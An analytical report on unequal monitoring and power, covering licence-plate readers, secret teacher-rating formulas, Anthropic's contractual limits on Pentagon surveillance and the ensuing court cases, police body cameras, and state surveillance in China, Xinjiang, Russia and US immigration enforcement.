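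Mistakes by number-plate cameras can be dangerous. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes how officers held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint in 2018 after a reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. CBS verified more than a dozen cases of wrongful stops or misuse.

Flock asks officers to enter a reason for each search, but this is a weak safeguard if nobody reads the answers. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. Flock introduced new controls in August 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*).

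States are also setting limits. Missouri now requires police to audit searches every month and to delete records within 30 days unless they relate to an active investigation. Wyoming lawmakers have considered a stricter bill that would require police to delete a record within three minutes unless the plate was relevant to an investigation or a violation of the law. Officers could still receive an alert about a stolen car, but could no longer look up where an ordinary driver had been the week before.

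## Who controls the systems and how far the controllers are watched

Several organisations usually share control of a monitoring system, so it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. Sharing control can also let one organisation restrain another. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to restrain the Pentagon this way, and the Pentagon punished it. Superiors heavily monitor many of the people who operate monitoring systems, such as police officers and team leaders, but much less is known about how closely anyone monitors the people at the top.

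### Five kinds of control

Control over a system is often split among the parties that pay for it, supply the model, set the threshold for a flag, can search the data or can switch the system off. Accenture helped build Rotterdam's fraud model, but city officials decided how many people to investigate. NEC supplies the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software, and the force sets the threshold for an alert. Flock Safety runs the number-plate network, while each police department decides whether officers elsewhere can search its records. In Amsterdam, one elected official ended the Smart Check pilot.

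The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that AI is mostly used "on us, not by us" and concentrates power among those who deploy it. That describes most of the systems covered so far, but a deployer may not fully understand its own system. For example, an agency that buys a score may know what it costs and whom it flags, but not how the supplier calculates it.

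### A contract with a secret formula

A lawsuit over teacher ratings in Houston, Texas, left an unusually clear record of who controlled what. In the early 2010s the city's school district paid the software company SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The software compared the pupils' estimated improvement with a predicted amount, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a class gained three points less than predicted and the standard error was two, the teacher scored −1.5, in the second-lowest of five bands.

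SAS supplied the model and kept its equations and source code as trade secrets. The district supplied the test data and decided how much the ratings would count in appraisals and in decisions about whose contract to end. Teachers could see their scores but could not check them, and the district neither audited the scores nor hired anyone to do so. It told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's rating.

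The teachers' union sued in 2014. Its expert testified that nobody outside SAS could reproduce the scores without the secret material. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. But he did not think SAS should have to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body bases job decisions on a formula too secret to challenge, the remedy is to stop it from using the formula. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

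The elected school board, like the court, could stop the system, and it had already let the contract lapse in 2016 after a tied vote on renewal. But the teachers had a union that could pay for an expert, and their contracts gave them a legal right to fair procedure. In most of the United States, a warehouse worker whom an employer can dismiss at will has neither advantage.

Trade secrecy also limits what journalists and researchers can find out. The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to treat commercial information as confidential, in a case about a newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food stamps. Businesses no longer had to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm, only that they normally kept the information private and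 had given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The ruling does not directly govern requests to city police forces or school districts, which fall under state laws.

Companies have a legitimate interest in stopping rivals from copying their software, and agencies worry that cheats will learn to avoid being flagged, but neither reason justifies hiding everything. An agency could publish a system's error rates, its threshold for flagging someone and the number of people flagged without releasing any code. It could also let an outside auditor examine the code in confidence. A public body has the most power to demand these terms before it signs a contract, when the supplier still wants the business.

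### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

A supplier can also write its own limits into a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

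These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, and it could not know whether the Pentagon kept to them because it had no direct view of how the department used the model. The version of Claude for national security customers recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not block a request.

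In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

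Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon's contract terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, but he argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not rule out mass surveillance. The statement objected to what the contract would allow and did not identify an existing mass surveillance programme.

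The Pentagon's main argument was that it could not depend on a company that might cut off access at any time because of its "ideological" views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In a memo, senior official Emil Michael said Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals ruling at length.

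The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company, and a firm that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something the public wants. But the government has a large say in what counts as lawful, which weakens this argument. Congress makes the statutes, but departments write many of the policies that interpret them and can rewrite those policies without a vote.

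### Two courts and two answers

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, partly because of what Anthropic had told the press. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the ban, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She cancelled the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

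A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. The majority held that good intentions were no defence, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

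The courts disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Both can be true, because a supplier in this position has considerable control over what future versions will do even though it has none over how a customer uses the current one.

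The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law was about deception and sabotage. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as saying it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. That seems the most important point for anyone hoping that suppliers will restrain their customers, because a company can keep its contract by quietly dropping its limits and may lose its other defence customers too if it defends them openly.

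Neither dispute is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's April appeal against an earlier, temporary order in Anthropic's favour was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

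Congress could settle part of the question. A defence bill under discussion in July would have stopped the government from using the label against an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). That would protect a supplier's right to refuse terms, but it would not require any supplier to refuse them.

### What a rival agreed to

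OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and relied more on technical controls. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a system that runs only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates and updates itself. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance* reports that, after a weekend of criticism, the company added a clause, tied to laws named in the contract, that rules out "intentionally" using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

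Critics doubted these terms would prevent much. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) noted that the contract refers to existing laws and department policies, which could change. Some critics also argued that intelligence powers already allow forms of surveillance that OpenAI says it prohibits. The word "intentionally" may leave another gap, since an analyst could collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

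Anthropic's contract had firmer limits than OpenAI's, but Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. OpenAI can see more of how its models are used but has weaker grounds for objecting. To be an effective check, a supplier would need firm limits, the ability to see whether they are obeyed, and the willingness to lose a large customer. Even then, the public would learn of a breach only if the supplier reported it, which secrecy rules might forbid for classified work.

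### Watched from above and from outside

Superiors and outsiders, such as the public, courts or press, can watch the people who control monitoring, but they do so for different purposes. A police chief may check an officer's location to see whether the officer is working, while a court may want to know whether the officer had grounds to stop someone. An organisation can monitor its staff constantly without disclosing anything to outsiders.

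Police officers in Europe, for example, report more monitoring at work than the average employee, and American officers log their patrols, radio calls and computer searches. Middle managers are also monitored. The software that times each warehouse picker also produces a total for the shift, which senior managers can use to rank supervisors. A supervisor who pushes pickers too hard may be trying to meet a target that somebody else set. More monitoring of such people would do little for those under them if it only measured whether they met the target.

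Body cameras could in principle monitor both the public and the police. In the largest early trial, researchers in the Washington, D.C., government randomly assigned 2,224 police officers to wear a camera or go without. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) found that the cameras had no detectable effect on officers' use of force or on complaints from the public.

The Washington result disappointed people who remembered a smaller trial in Rialto, California, where force fell by about half on shifts with cameras and complaints dropped by around 90% from the year before. Cameras could still work despite the Washington result. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, which would have narrowed any difference, and officers may also have been used to scrutiny because bystanders carry phones. But a sample of that size should have revealed an effect close to Rialto's.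 A 2020 review of 30 studies, led by the criminologist Cynthia Lum, found no consistent effect on force. It found signs that cameras reduce complaints, though people may simply complain less when they know a recording exists.

Control of the footage may matter more than the camera. In Washington the officer switches the camera on, and the police department stores the recording and first decides who can see it. The public can request footage, but the department can redact or withhold it. Since 2020 the city has had to publish recordings soon after a death or serious use of force involving police, which lets people outside the department monitor the police in a small number of the gravest cases. The 2020 review also found tentative evidence that cameras reduce force when officers have less freedom to turn them off.

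### Predicting misconduct by police

Police departments could also score their own officers for risk of misconduct. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, tested this on Chicago police records. They found that misconduct is partly predictable, and that the predictions do more than pick out officers who attract more complaints because they make many arrests. Many officers at risk of misconduct on duty were also at higher risk of trouble off duty, which suggests that some of them need help as well as discipline.

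Machine learning predicted police misconduct best, but a simple count of past complaints also worked. Cities pay large sums to settle misconduct claims, and Stoddard and colleagues estimated that using this count to choose officers for preventive training could save more public money than the training costs.

When serious misconduct is rare, most of the officers a model flags may be flagged wrongly, as with claimants. Suppose 240 of a city's 12,000 officers, or 2%, will commit serious misconduct in the next few years. If a model flags 600 officers and finds 60 of the 240, it does five times better than chance, but nine out of ten flags are false. Dismissing officers on that basis would be grossly unfair, but most proposals for such systems involve offering them training or a talk with a supervisor, which would not be.

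Police departments make little use of such predictions about their own officers. Many American forces have "early intervention" systems, but these generally rely on simple triggers, such as a certain number of complaints in a year. Chicago's internal affairs division tried predictive software on its officers in the 1990s and dropped it after the police union objected. In 2020 the department began piloting a new system for officers in a single district. By then it had given risk scores to about 400,000 members of the public and closed that programme. Most of those people did not know their scores, and they had no union to object for them.

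Officers' objections still deserve consideration, because a complaint is only an allegation and officers in busy districts receive more complaints. Residents could raise similar objections to the use of arrests in Chicago's public scores.

### Federal staff in 2025

Monitoring from above can also make officials less willing to resist improper orders. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump administration officials had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to monitor staff communications for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE. The extent of any such monitoring remains unclear.

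Two months earlier, federal workers had received an email telling them to list five things they had done in the past week. NBC News reported, again from unnamed sources, that the replies would go into an AI system to help judge whose jobs were necessary.

Reuters reported that DOGE staff communicated on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, which could break federal rules on keeping records. If the report is right, DOGE could inspect civil servants' emails, but its own messages might have been deleted before a court or journalist could read them. Even a rumour of monitoring could discourage civil servants from putting objections in writing.

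### France's ban on profiling judges

France has gone furthest in protecting judges and court clerks from algorithmic monitoring. A law of March 2019 forbids reusing their names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The law accompanied a plan to put far more court decisions online, where software could easily sort them by judge.

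A few years earlier, the French lawyer Michaël Benesty had already used published decisions to compare how often individual judges rejected foreigners' appeals against orders to leave the country, and found large differences. In the United States, the research organisation TRAC publishes each immigration judge's record on asylum claims by name. The judges range from those who refuse few applicants to those who refuse nearly all.

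Defenders of the ban argue that profiling would expose judges to pressure and help wealthy litigants seek out a favourable court. France's Constitutional Council accepted both reasons when it upheld the rule. Raw comparisons between judges can also mislead. A judge who hears mostly weak appeals will reject more of them, and many French courts decide cases in panels, so the presiding judge's name does not show how that judge voted.

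These are good reasons for careful statistics, but a criminal ban prevents those too. A foreigner whose appeal depends on which judge hears it has a strong interest in knowing that. The fear of unfair profiling also applies to French benefit claimants, whom the family benefits agency continues to score. Judges, unlike claimants, need independence, and higher courts can still correct individual decisions. But the ban makes patterns across hundreds of decisions harder to see. A narrower rule could let approved researchers study named judges and publish the results without names.

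### Senior executives and the missing evidence

The law already makes some of what senior executives do public. American listed companies must publish their top executives' pay, and those executives must usually report trades in the company's shares within two business days. But these rules cover money and reveal little about how executives spend their working time or what they write to one another.

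Firms usually hold executives' emails on the same servers as everyone else's, so a lack of data is not the main obstacle to monitoring them. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, after an investigation that found no other such relationships. After an anonymous tip in 2020, the company searched its email system, where the first investigation had not looked, and found evidence of three more. Easterbrook later returned more than $105 million in cash and shares.

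One case is not enough to establish how closely companies usually watch their leaders, and there is little data on the question. The European survey of workers counts shift supervisors and company directors together as managers. In employer surveys, managers report which tools their firms use on workers, but not which tools track the board. To learn how more than 1,100 chief executives spent their time, the economist Oriana Bandiera and colleagues phoned the executives or their assistants every day for a week. The executives had agreed to take part, whereas few workers who use handheld scanners are given a choice about being monitored.

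Evidence is also missing about the officials who configure public systems. Police forces publish some figures on stops, but few agencies record how often a manager changes a threshold, who approves the change or whether anyone is disciplined for a bad setting. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, note that there is no overall measure of how AI is shifting power between groups, and propose that experts and affected groups choose indicators for one. They argue that nobody can be held accountable until someone can explain what happened. Any overall score would face the weighting problem that makes a single measure of monitoring asymmetry misleading, but the separate indicators would still be useful. Surveys could start by asking directors the same nine questions about monitoring that interviewers put to lorry drivers.

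## What states have done with the monitoring they control

The best evidence that monitoring strengthens a government's hold on power comes from China. Police there buy more facial recognition after local unrest, and unrest then seems to start less easily. Chinese counties with new surveillance systems have also detained more activists, while their welfare spending grew more slowly. In the United States, the government has used tax and health records to find people to deport, though courts have blocked some of this use.

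### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, a database of almost 3 million government contracts, and company records identifying 7,837 firms that make facial recognition software. The contracts show what police and other public bodies bought. One police department's contract called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

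The study compared prefectures, administrative areas between a province and a county. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of variation) higher, police purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Unrest and purchases could rise together without one causing the other. For example, a fast-growing city might have both more disputes and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture with itself over time and adjusted for income, population and government revenue.

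Police in China also bought more facial recognition after unrest that the weather had helped to bring about. On a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in one city join in, but it is unlikely to affect the police's software budget directly. This makes it much more likely that the unrest itself prompted the purchases.

It was harder to test whether the software worked. Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of unrest. The researchers instead compared how much weather that favours unrest increased it in different places. Where police had built up one standard deviation more facial recognition, this effect was about a quarter smaller. Where they had built up both software and cameras, it was more than halved. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals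 and schools, made no detectable difference.

Although the weather is close to random, the police's earlier purchases were not, and places that bought a lot may also have tightened control in other ways. Adjusting for police hiring barely changed the result, however. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Only a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

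The suppliers also benefited. Within two years of winning its first police contract from a prefecture with relatively high recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten (49%) more software products than it otherwise would have. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm's chance of starting to export roughly tripled. The government therefore pays for technology that helps it control unrest, and the contracts help firms develop more of it. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry.

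### Arresting organisers instead of winning people over

Better information may also change what a government does for its citizens. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes two ways an authoritarian government can prevent an uprising. It can spend on welfare and public services for everyone, so that moderately discontented people stay at home, or it can arrest the committed opponents who would organise them. To make these arrests, the government must know who the opponents are, but people who fear the police hide their views.

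Suppose a county has 50 potential organisers. Enough extra welfare to keep everyone else quiet costs 10 million yuan, and detaining one person costs 50,000 yuan. If only one suspect in ten is an organiser, the police must detain 500 people to catch all 50. That costs 25 million yuan, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance raises the share to one in two, the police need to detain only 100 people, at a cost of 5 million yuan. The government then has a reason to switch from welfare to detention, which would leave 100 people in detention, half of them by mistake, and everyone else without the extra welfare.

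Xu tested this idea using the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme that reached different counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The system tracked blacklisted petitioners, people who take complaints to higher authorities. If one booked a ticket to Beijing, it alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added networks of street cameras.

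Counties in prefectures that had completed the first phase by 2005 later spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than other counties, depending on the statistical method. In counties that piloted the camera networks, the annual number of known political detentions rose by about 0.1, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. That is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to about one extra known detention per county every ten years. The detention data come from lists compiled by human rights groups, which must miss some cases.

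The gap in detentions between pilot counties and other counties had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but could not test either explanation.

The evidence that surveillance reduced welfare is more mixed. After the first phase, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with completed systems, and the shortfall was larger than the increase in security spending. Xu takes this as a sign that officials were not simply moving money from one budget to the other. But education spending showed no clear change. Counties with camera networks had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but no detectable shortfall in the number of welfare centres or school pupils.

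The government did not choose the counties at random, although detentions and security spending had followed similar trends beforehand. The first phase was mainly linked databases and identity checks, so a government can benefit from this kind of monitoring without advanced AI.

### Xinjiang's lists of suspects

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data on residents and flags people for investigation. For Human Rights Watch's report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company reverse-engineered a 2017 version of the app officials use to access the platform.

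The IJOP linked information to each person's national identity number. It tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored people's use of electricity and petrol stations. Officials entered other details by hand, including a person's height and the colour of their car. The system flagged people who used someone else's phone or an unusual amount of electricity, or who left their registered area without permission. The app treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with behaviour such as "often avoiding using the front door".

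The platform then sent officials lists of people to investigate, and the officials decided whom to detain. Those detained had no right to a lawyer, and neither courts nor prosecutors appear to have been involved.

A leaked government bulletin shows that the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in six days of June 2017, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training" centres and criminally detaining another 706. ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation*, from the journalists' consortium that coordinated the reporting, gives the same figure for the centres. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

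Another leaked file lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and the reasons for their detention. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found that officials had cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of them, and had not accused even those people of violence. One woman's entry recorded four calls from a foreign number, and her sister answered when researchers called it.

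China says it uses these systems to fight terrorism, and Xinjiang had suffered violent attacks, including a 2014 market bombing. But most of the reasons on the list have little to do with violence. They include studying the Quran without permission, travelling to another city and being born after the 1980s.

The software also monitored the officials who used it and scored them on how well they completed their tasks. This pressured them to carry out orders and gave residents no protection. One official told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had led officers to detain people "randomly", including drunks and people who argued with neighbours. Later, officials had so many flags to check that they coached residents to give acceptable answers. The platform supplied many of the names, but the official's account suggests that the quotas strongly influenced how many people were detained.

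Officials have since used IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's actions in Xinjiang "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", according to The Rights Practice's *Joint Statement on Second Anniversary of UN OHCHR Assessment* (2024). China rejected the findings.

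### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) asked whether systems like the IJOP share features with those used in democracies. They used public documents, audits and news reports to compare six systems at ten stages, from each system's original idea to its current state. At each stage they looked for features that could help a government coerce people, avoid accountability or exclude minorities.

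| System | Country | Purpose | A weakness the study found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States | Tracking vehicles | Vague reasons for searches | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding wanted people | Wide police discretion | Expanding |
| Smart Check | Netherlands | Screening welfare claims | Bias against non-Dutch applicants in early tests | Abandoned |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Very brief human checks | Reportedly dropped |
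| IJOP | China | Flagging people in Xinjiang | Arbitrary signs of suspicion | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Paying metro fares by face | Use against protesters | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues found no clear divide between democracies and autocracies in the features, though they had expected large differences. Several systems in both kinds of state drew on many linked databases, operated under weak laws or relied on human checks that users could skip. For example, Israel's military says analysts verify that each target Lavender identifies is lawful, but investigative reports found that some analysts spent only 20 seconds confirming that the target was male.

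Sfera is the clearest case of repurposing. Moscow introduced it as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests. They also arrested past protesters shortly before major holidays, though no new protest had begun. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and security services.

The study also found that a system can escape oversight even when no one controls it centrally. Responsibility for Flock's network is split among the company, police departments and private customers, so a regulator has no single body to hold to account.

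Six selected cases cannot show how common these practices are. Sania and colleagues chose systems that already counted as surveillance or predictive policing and had enough public documentation in English. They looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later research. The features they found therefore cannot explain why outcomes differed. Smart Check and the IJOP both relied on sensitive data about vulnerable people, but an elected official closed Smart Check after a pilot, while the IJOP helped to fill internment camps. Courts, elections and a free press are plausible reasons for the difference, but the study was not designed to measure their effect.

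Barez, Friend and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that work, are less confident in those institutions. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, they argue that the institutions offer "at best partial resistance" when a government invokes security or companies stand to profit. In recent American immigration enforcement, the government has invoked security and companies have stood to profit.

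### Tax, health and benefit records in the United States

In 2025 the Trump administration began using records from civilian agencies to find immigrants it wanted to deport. Many people without legal status file tax returns, and for decades the IRS had assured them it would keep their details confidential. In April the Treasury agreed to let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) request the addresses of people under criminal investigation, which tax law allows in some circumstances. The acting head of the IRS resigned soon afterwards. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

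In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, blocked further sharing under this policy. The law requires an agency to provide a person's address when it asks the IRS for information about them. Kollar-Kotelly later found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality rules about 42,695 times by answering requests that lacked a proper address. In February 2026 an appeals court hearing a separate case declined to block the agreement. The two rulings are compatible because an agency can break the law while carrying out an agreement whose terms are lawful.

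The government also gave ICE access to data from Medicaid, which insures more than 70 million people on low incomes. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in California at first stopped ICE from using their residents' data. In December 2025 he ruled that ICE could use basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical records. Another judge stopped the Agriculture Department from punishing states that refused to hand over the records of people who receive food aid.

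Software makes such records much easier to use. In April 2025 ICE awarded the data company Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system to help the agency choose whom to deport and track who has left. In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows potential targets on a map and scores how likely each address is to be current. Its data reportedly included addresses from the health department, which runs Medicaid. Palantir denies building a master database of Americans and says its customers control their own data.

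The administration argues that agencies should share data the government already holds. A March 2025 executive order directed them to remove "information silos" to find waste and fraud. Officials also say the data help them locate dangerous criminals and keep ineligible people off benefits. These aims are legitimate, and checking Medicaid eligibility is close to the reason the data exist, but using a patient's address to arrest them is much further from it.

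Repurposing data also penalises people for obeying the law. An immigrant who gave the IRS a correct address is now easier to find than one who never filed a return. If people respond by avoiding tax offices and clinics, the government will lose revenue and accurate records, and some families will go without care they are entitled to.

This case shows how quickly a new administration can use existing records for a purpose that the people in them never expected. The courts slowed this down, but ICE had already had the addresses for three months when a judge blocked the sharing of tax data in November 2025. Unlike the Chinese studies, the case does not show a government using monitoring to prevent protest or stay in office.

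### Failures and reversals

Monitoring often gives governments less control than they expect. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that precise repression is impossible because real threats are so rare. If ten people in a million are a real threat, a system that is 99% accurate will wrongly flag about 10,000 others. A government can make the system less sensitive and miss more opponents, or make it more sensitive and anger more innocent people.

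China's pandemic health codes restricted the movements of anyone whose phone showed red. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. The misuse caused an outcry, and the authorities punished several of the officials responsible. That November, people in many cities protested against pandemic controls, and in December the government abandoned most of the controls. Economic strain also contributed to the reversal, and police still detained some of the protesters.

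Iran installed street cameras to identify women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but many women continued to defy the rules. The cameras also failed to prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

Surveillance might even encourage dissent. *State surveillance and collective dissent* (Nandong) uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also give citizens an opportunity to coordinate. The model does not estimate how often this happens.

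The argument from base rates is strongest where a government is harmed by its own mistakes. In Xinjiang, officials locked up most of the people the system flagged, so a high rate of false positives did little to restrain them. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is much better at recognising a known person than at predicting who will become a threat. Moscow's police used it to arrest people who had protested before, which required only recognition.

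A monitoring system is hard to reverse when the government controls the courts or can ignore them. Moscow police used metro cameras to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he protested alone in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court's authority, and Sfera, the metro's camera system, continued to expand.

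## Whether unequal monitoring predicts how AI could concentrate power

Benefit claimants, people on police watchlists and Uyghurs in Xinjiang have little say over the systems that monitor them. If these systems are an early form of AI-enabled power concentration, the way they spread should help forecast who will gain or lose power. So far it has been only a partial guide. Governments clearly put monitoring data to new uses, but the evidence for other predictions is mixed or thin. In the leading theories, AI-enabled power concentration also depends less on whom organisations monitor today than on who will control AI that can do the work of officials, soldiers and employees.

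### Four predictions

If monitoring asymmetry foreshadows a wider concentration of power, at least four things should happen, and each could turn out not to.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring starts with people who have the least recourse and spreads upward | New tools start just as often with well-protected groups, or never spread beyond the weakest |
| Organisations repurpose the data | Most data stay in their original use, even when another agency wants them |
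| The people in control win exemptions | Controllers usually face the same monitoring and disclosure as everyone else |
| Monitored people lose bargaining power | Their pay, benefits and conditions hold up as well as those of similar people whom nobody monitors |

Public agencies fit the prediction about recourse better than employers do. Welfare agencies score claimants, and American officials have searched tax and health records to find immigrants. AI companies' limits on military surveillance also protect people unequally, because they cover Americans and leave the rest of the world a legitimate target, as Irion argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*. But at work, monitoring hardly varies with pay, and European cleaners and labourers report less of it than managers do.

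Chicago's police tried predictive software on their own officers before they scored residents, but dropped it after the officers' union objected. People's ability to challenge monitoring may therefore affect where it lasts more than where it starts. There are few clear examples of monitoring spreading to more powerful people, although officials in Xinjiang now use the region's surveillance data to vet applicants for police jobs. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because journalists and campaigners look hardest at systems that affect vulnerable people.

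The strongest evidence is for repurposing, in which data collected for one purpose is used for another. Moscow's police used a metro payment system to detain protesters, and American schools used number-plate cameras to check where families lived. But these cases drew attention because the data was repurposed, and nobody has counted the databases that never were. The IRS's sharing of immigrants' addresses suggests that the risk may depend more on who wins the next election than on how long a database has gone without being repurposed.

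The prediction that those who control monitoring will be exempt from it holds better for scrutiny from outside than for monitoring within their own institutions. European police officers report more monitoring at work than most employees, and the software in Xinjiang scored the officials who used it. But France made it a crime to profile judges by name, and Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police. Senior executives may also be largely exempt from monitoring, though surveys have not asked about them separately.

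Researchers have hardly tested the prediction about bargaining power, and the Kenyan minibus experiment had mixed results for drivers. A better test would follow a firm that introduces tracking at its depots in random order and compare pay and staff turnover at depots with and without tracking.

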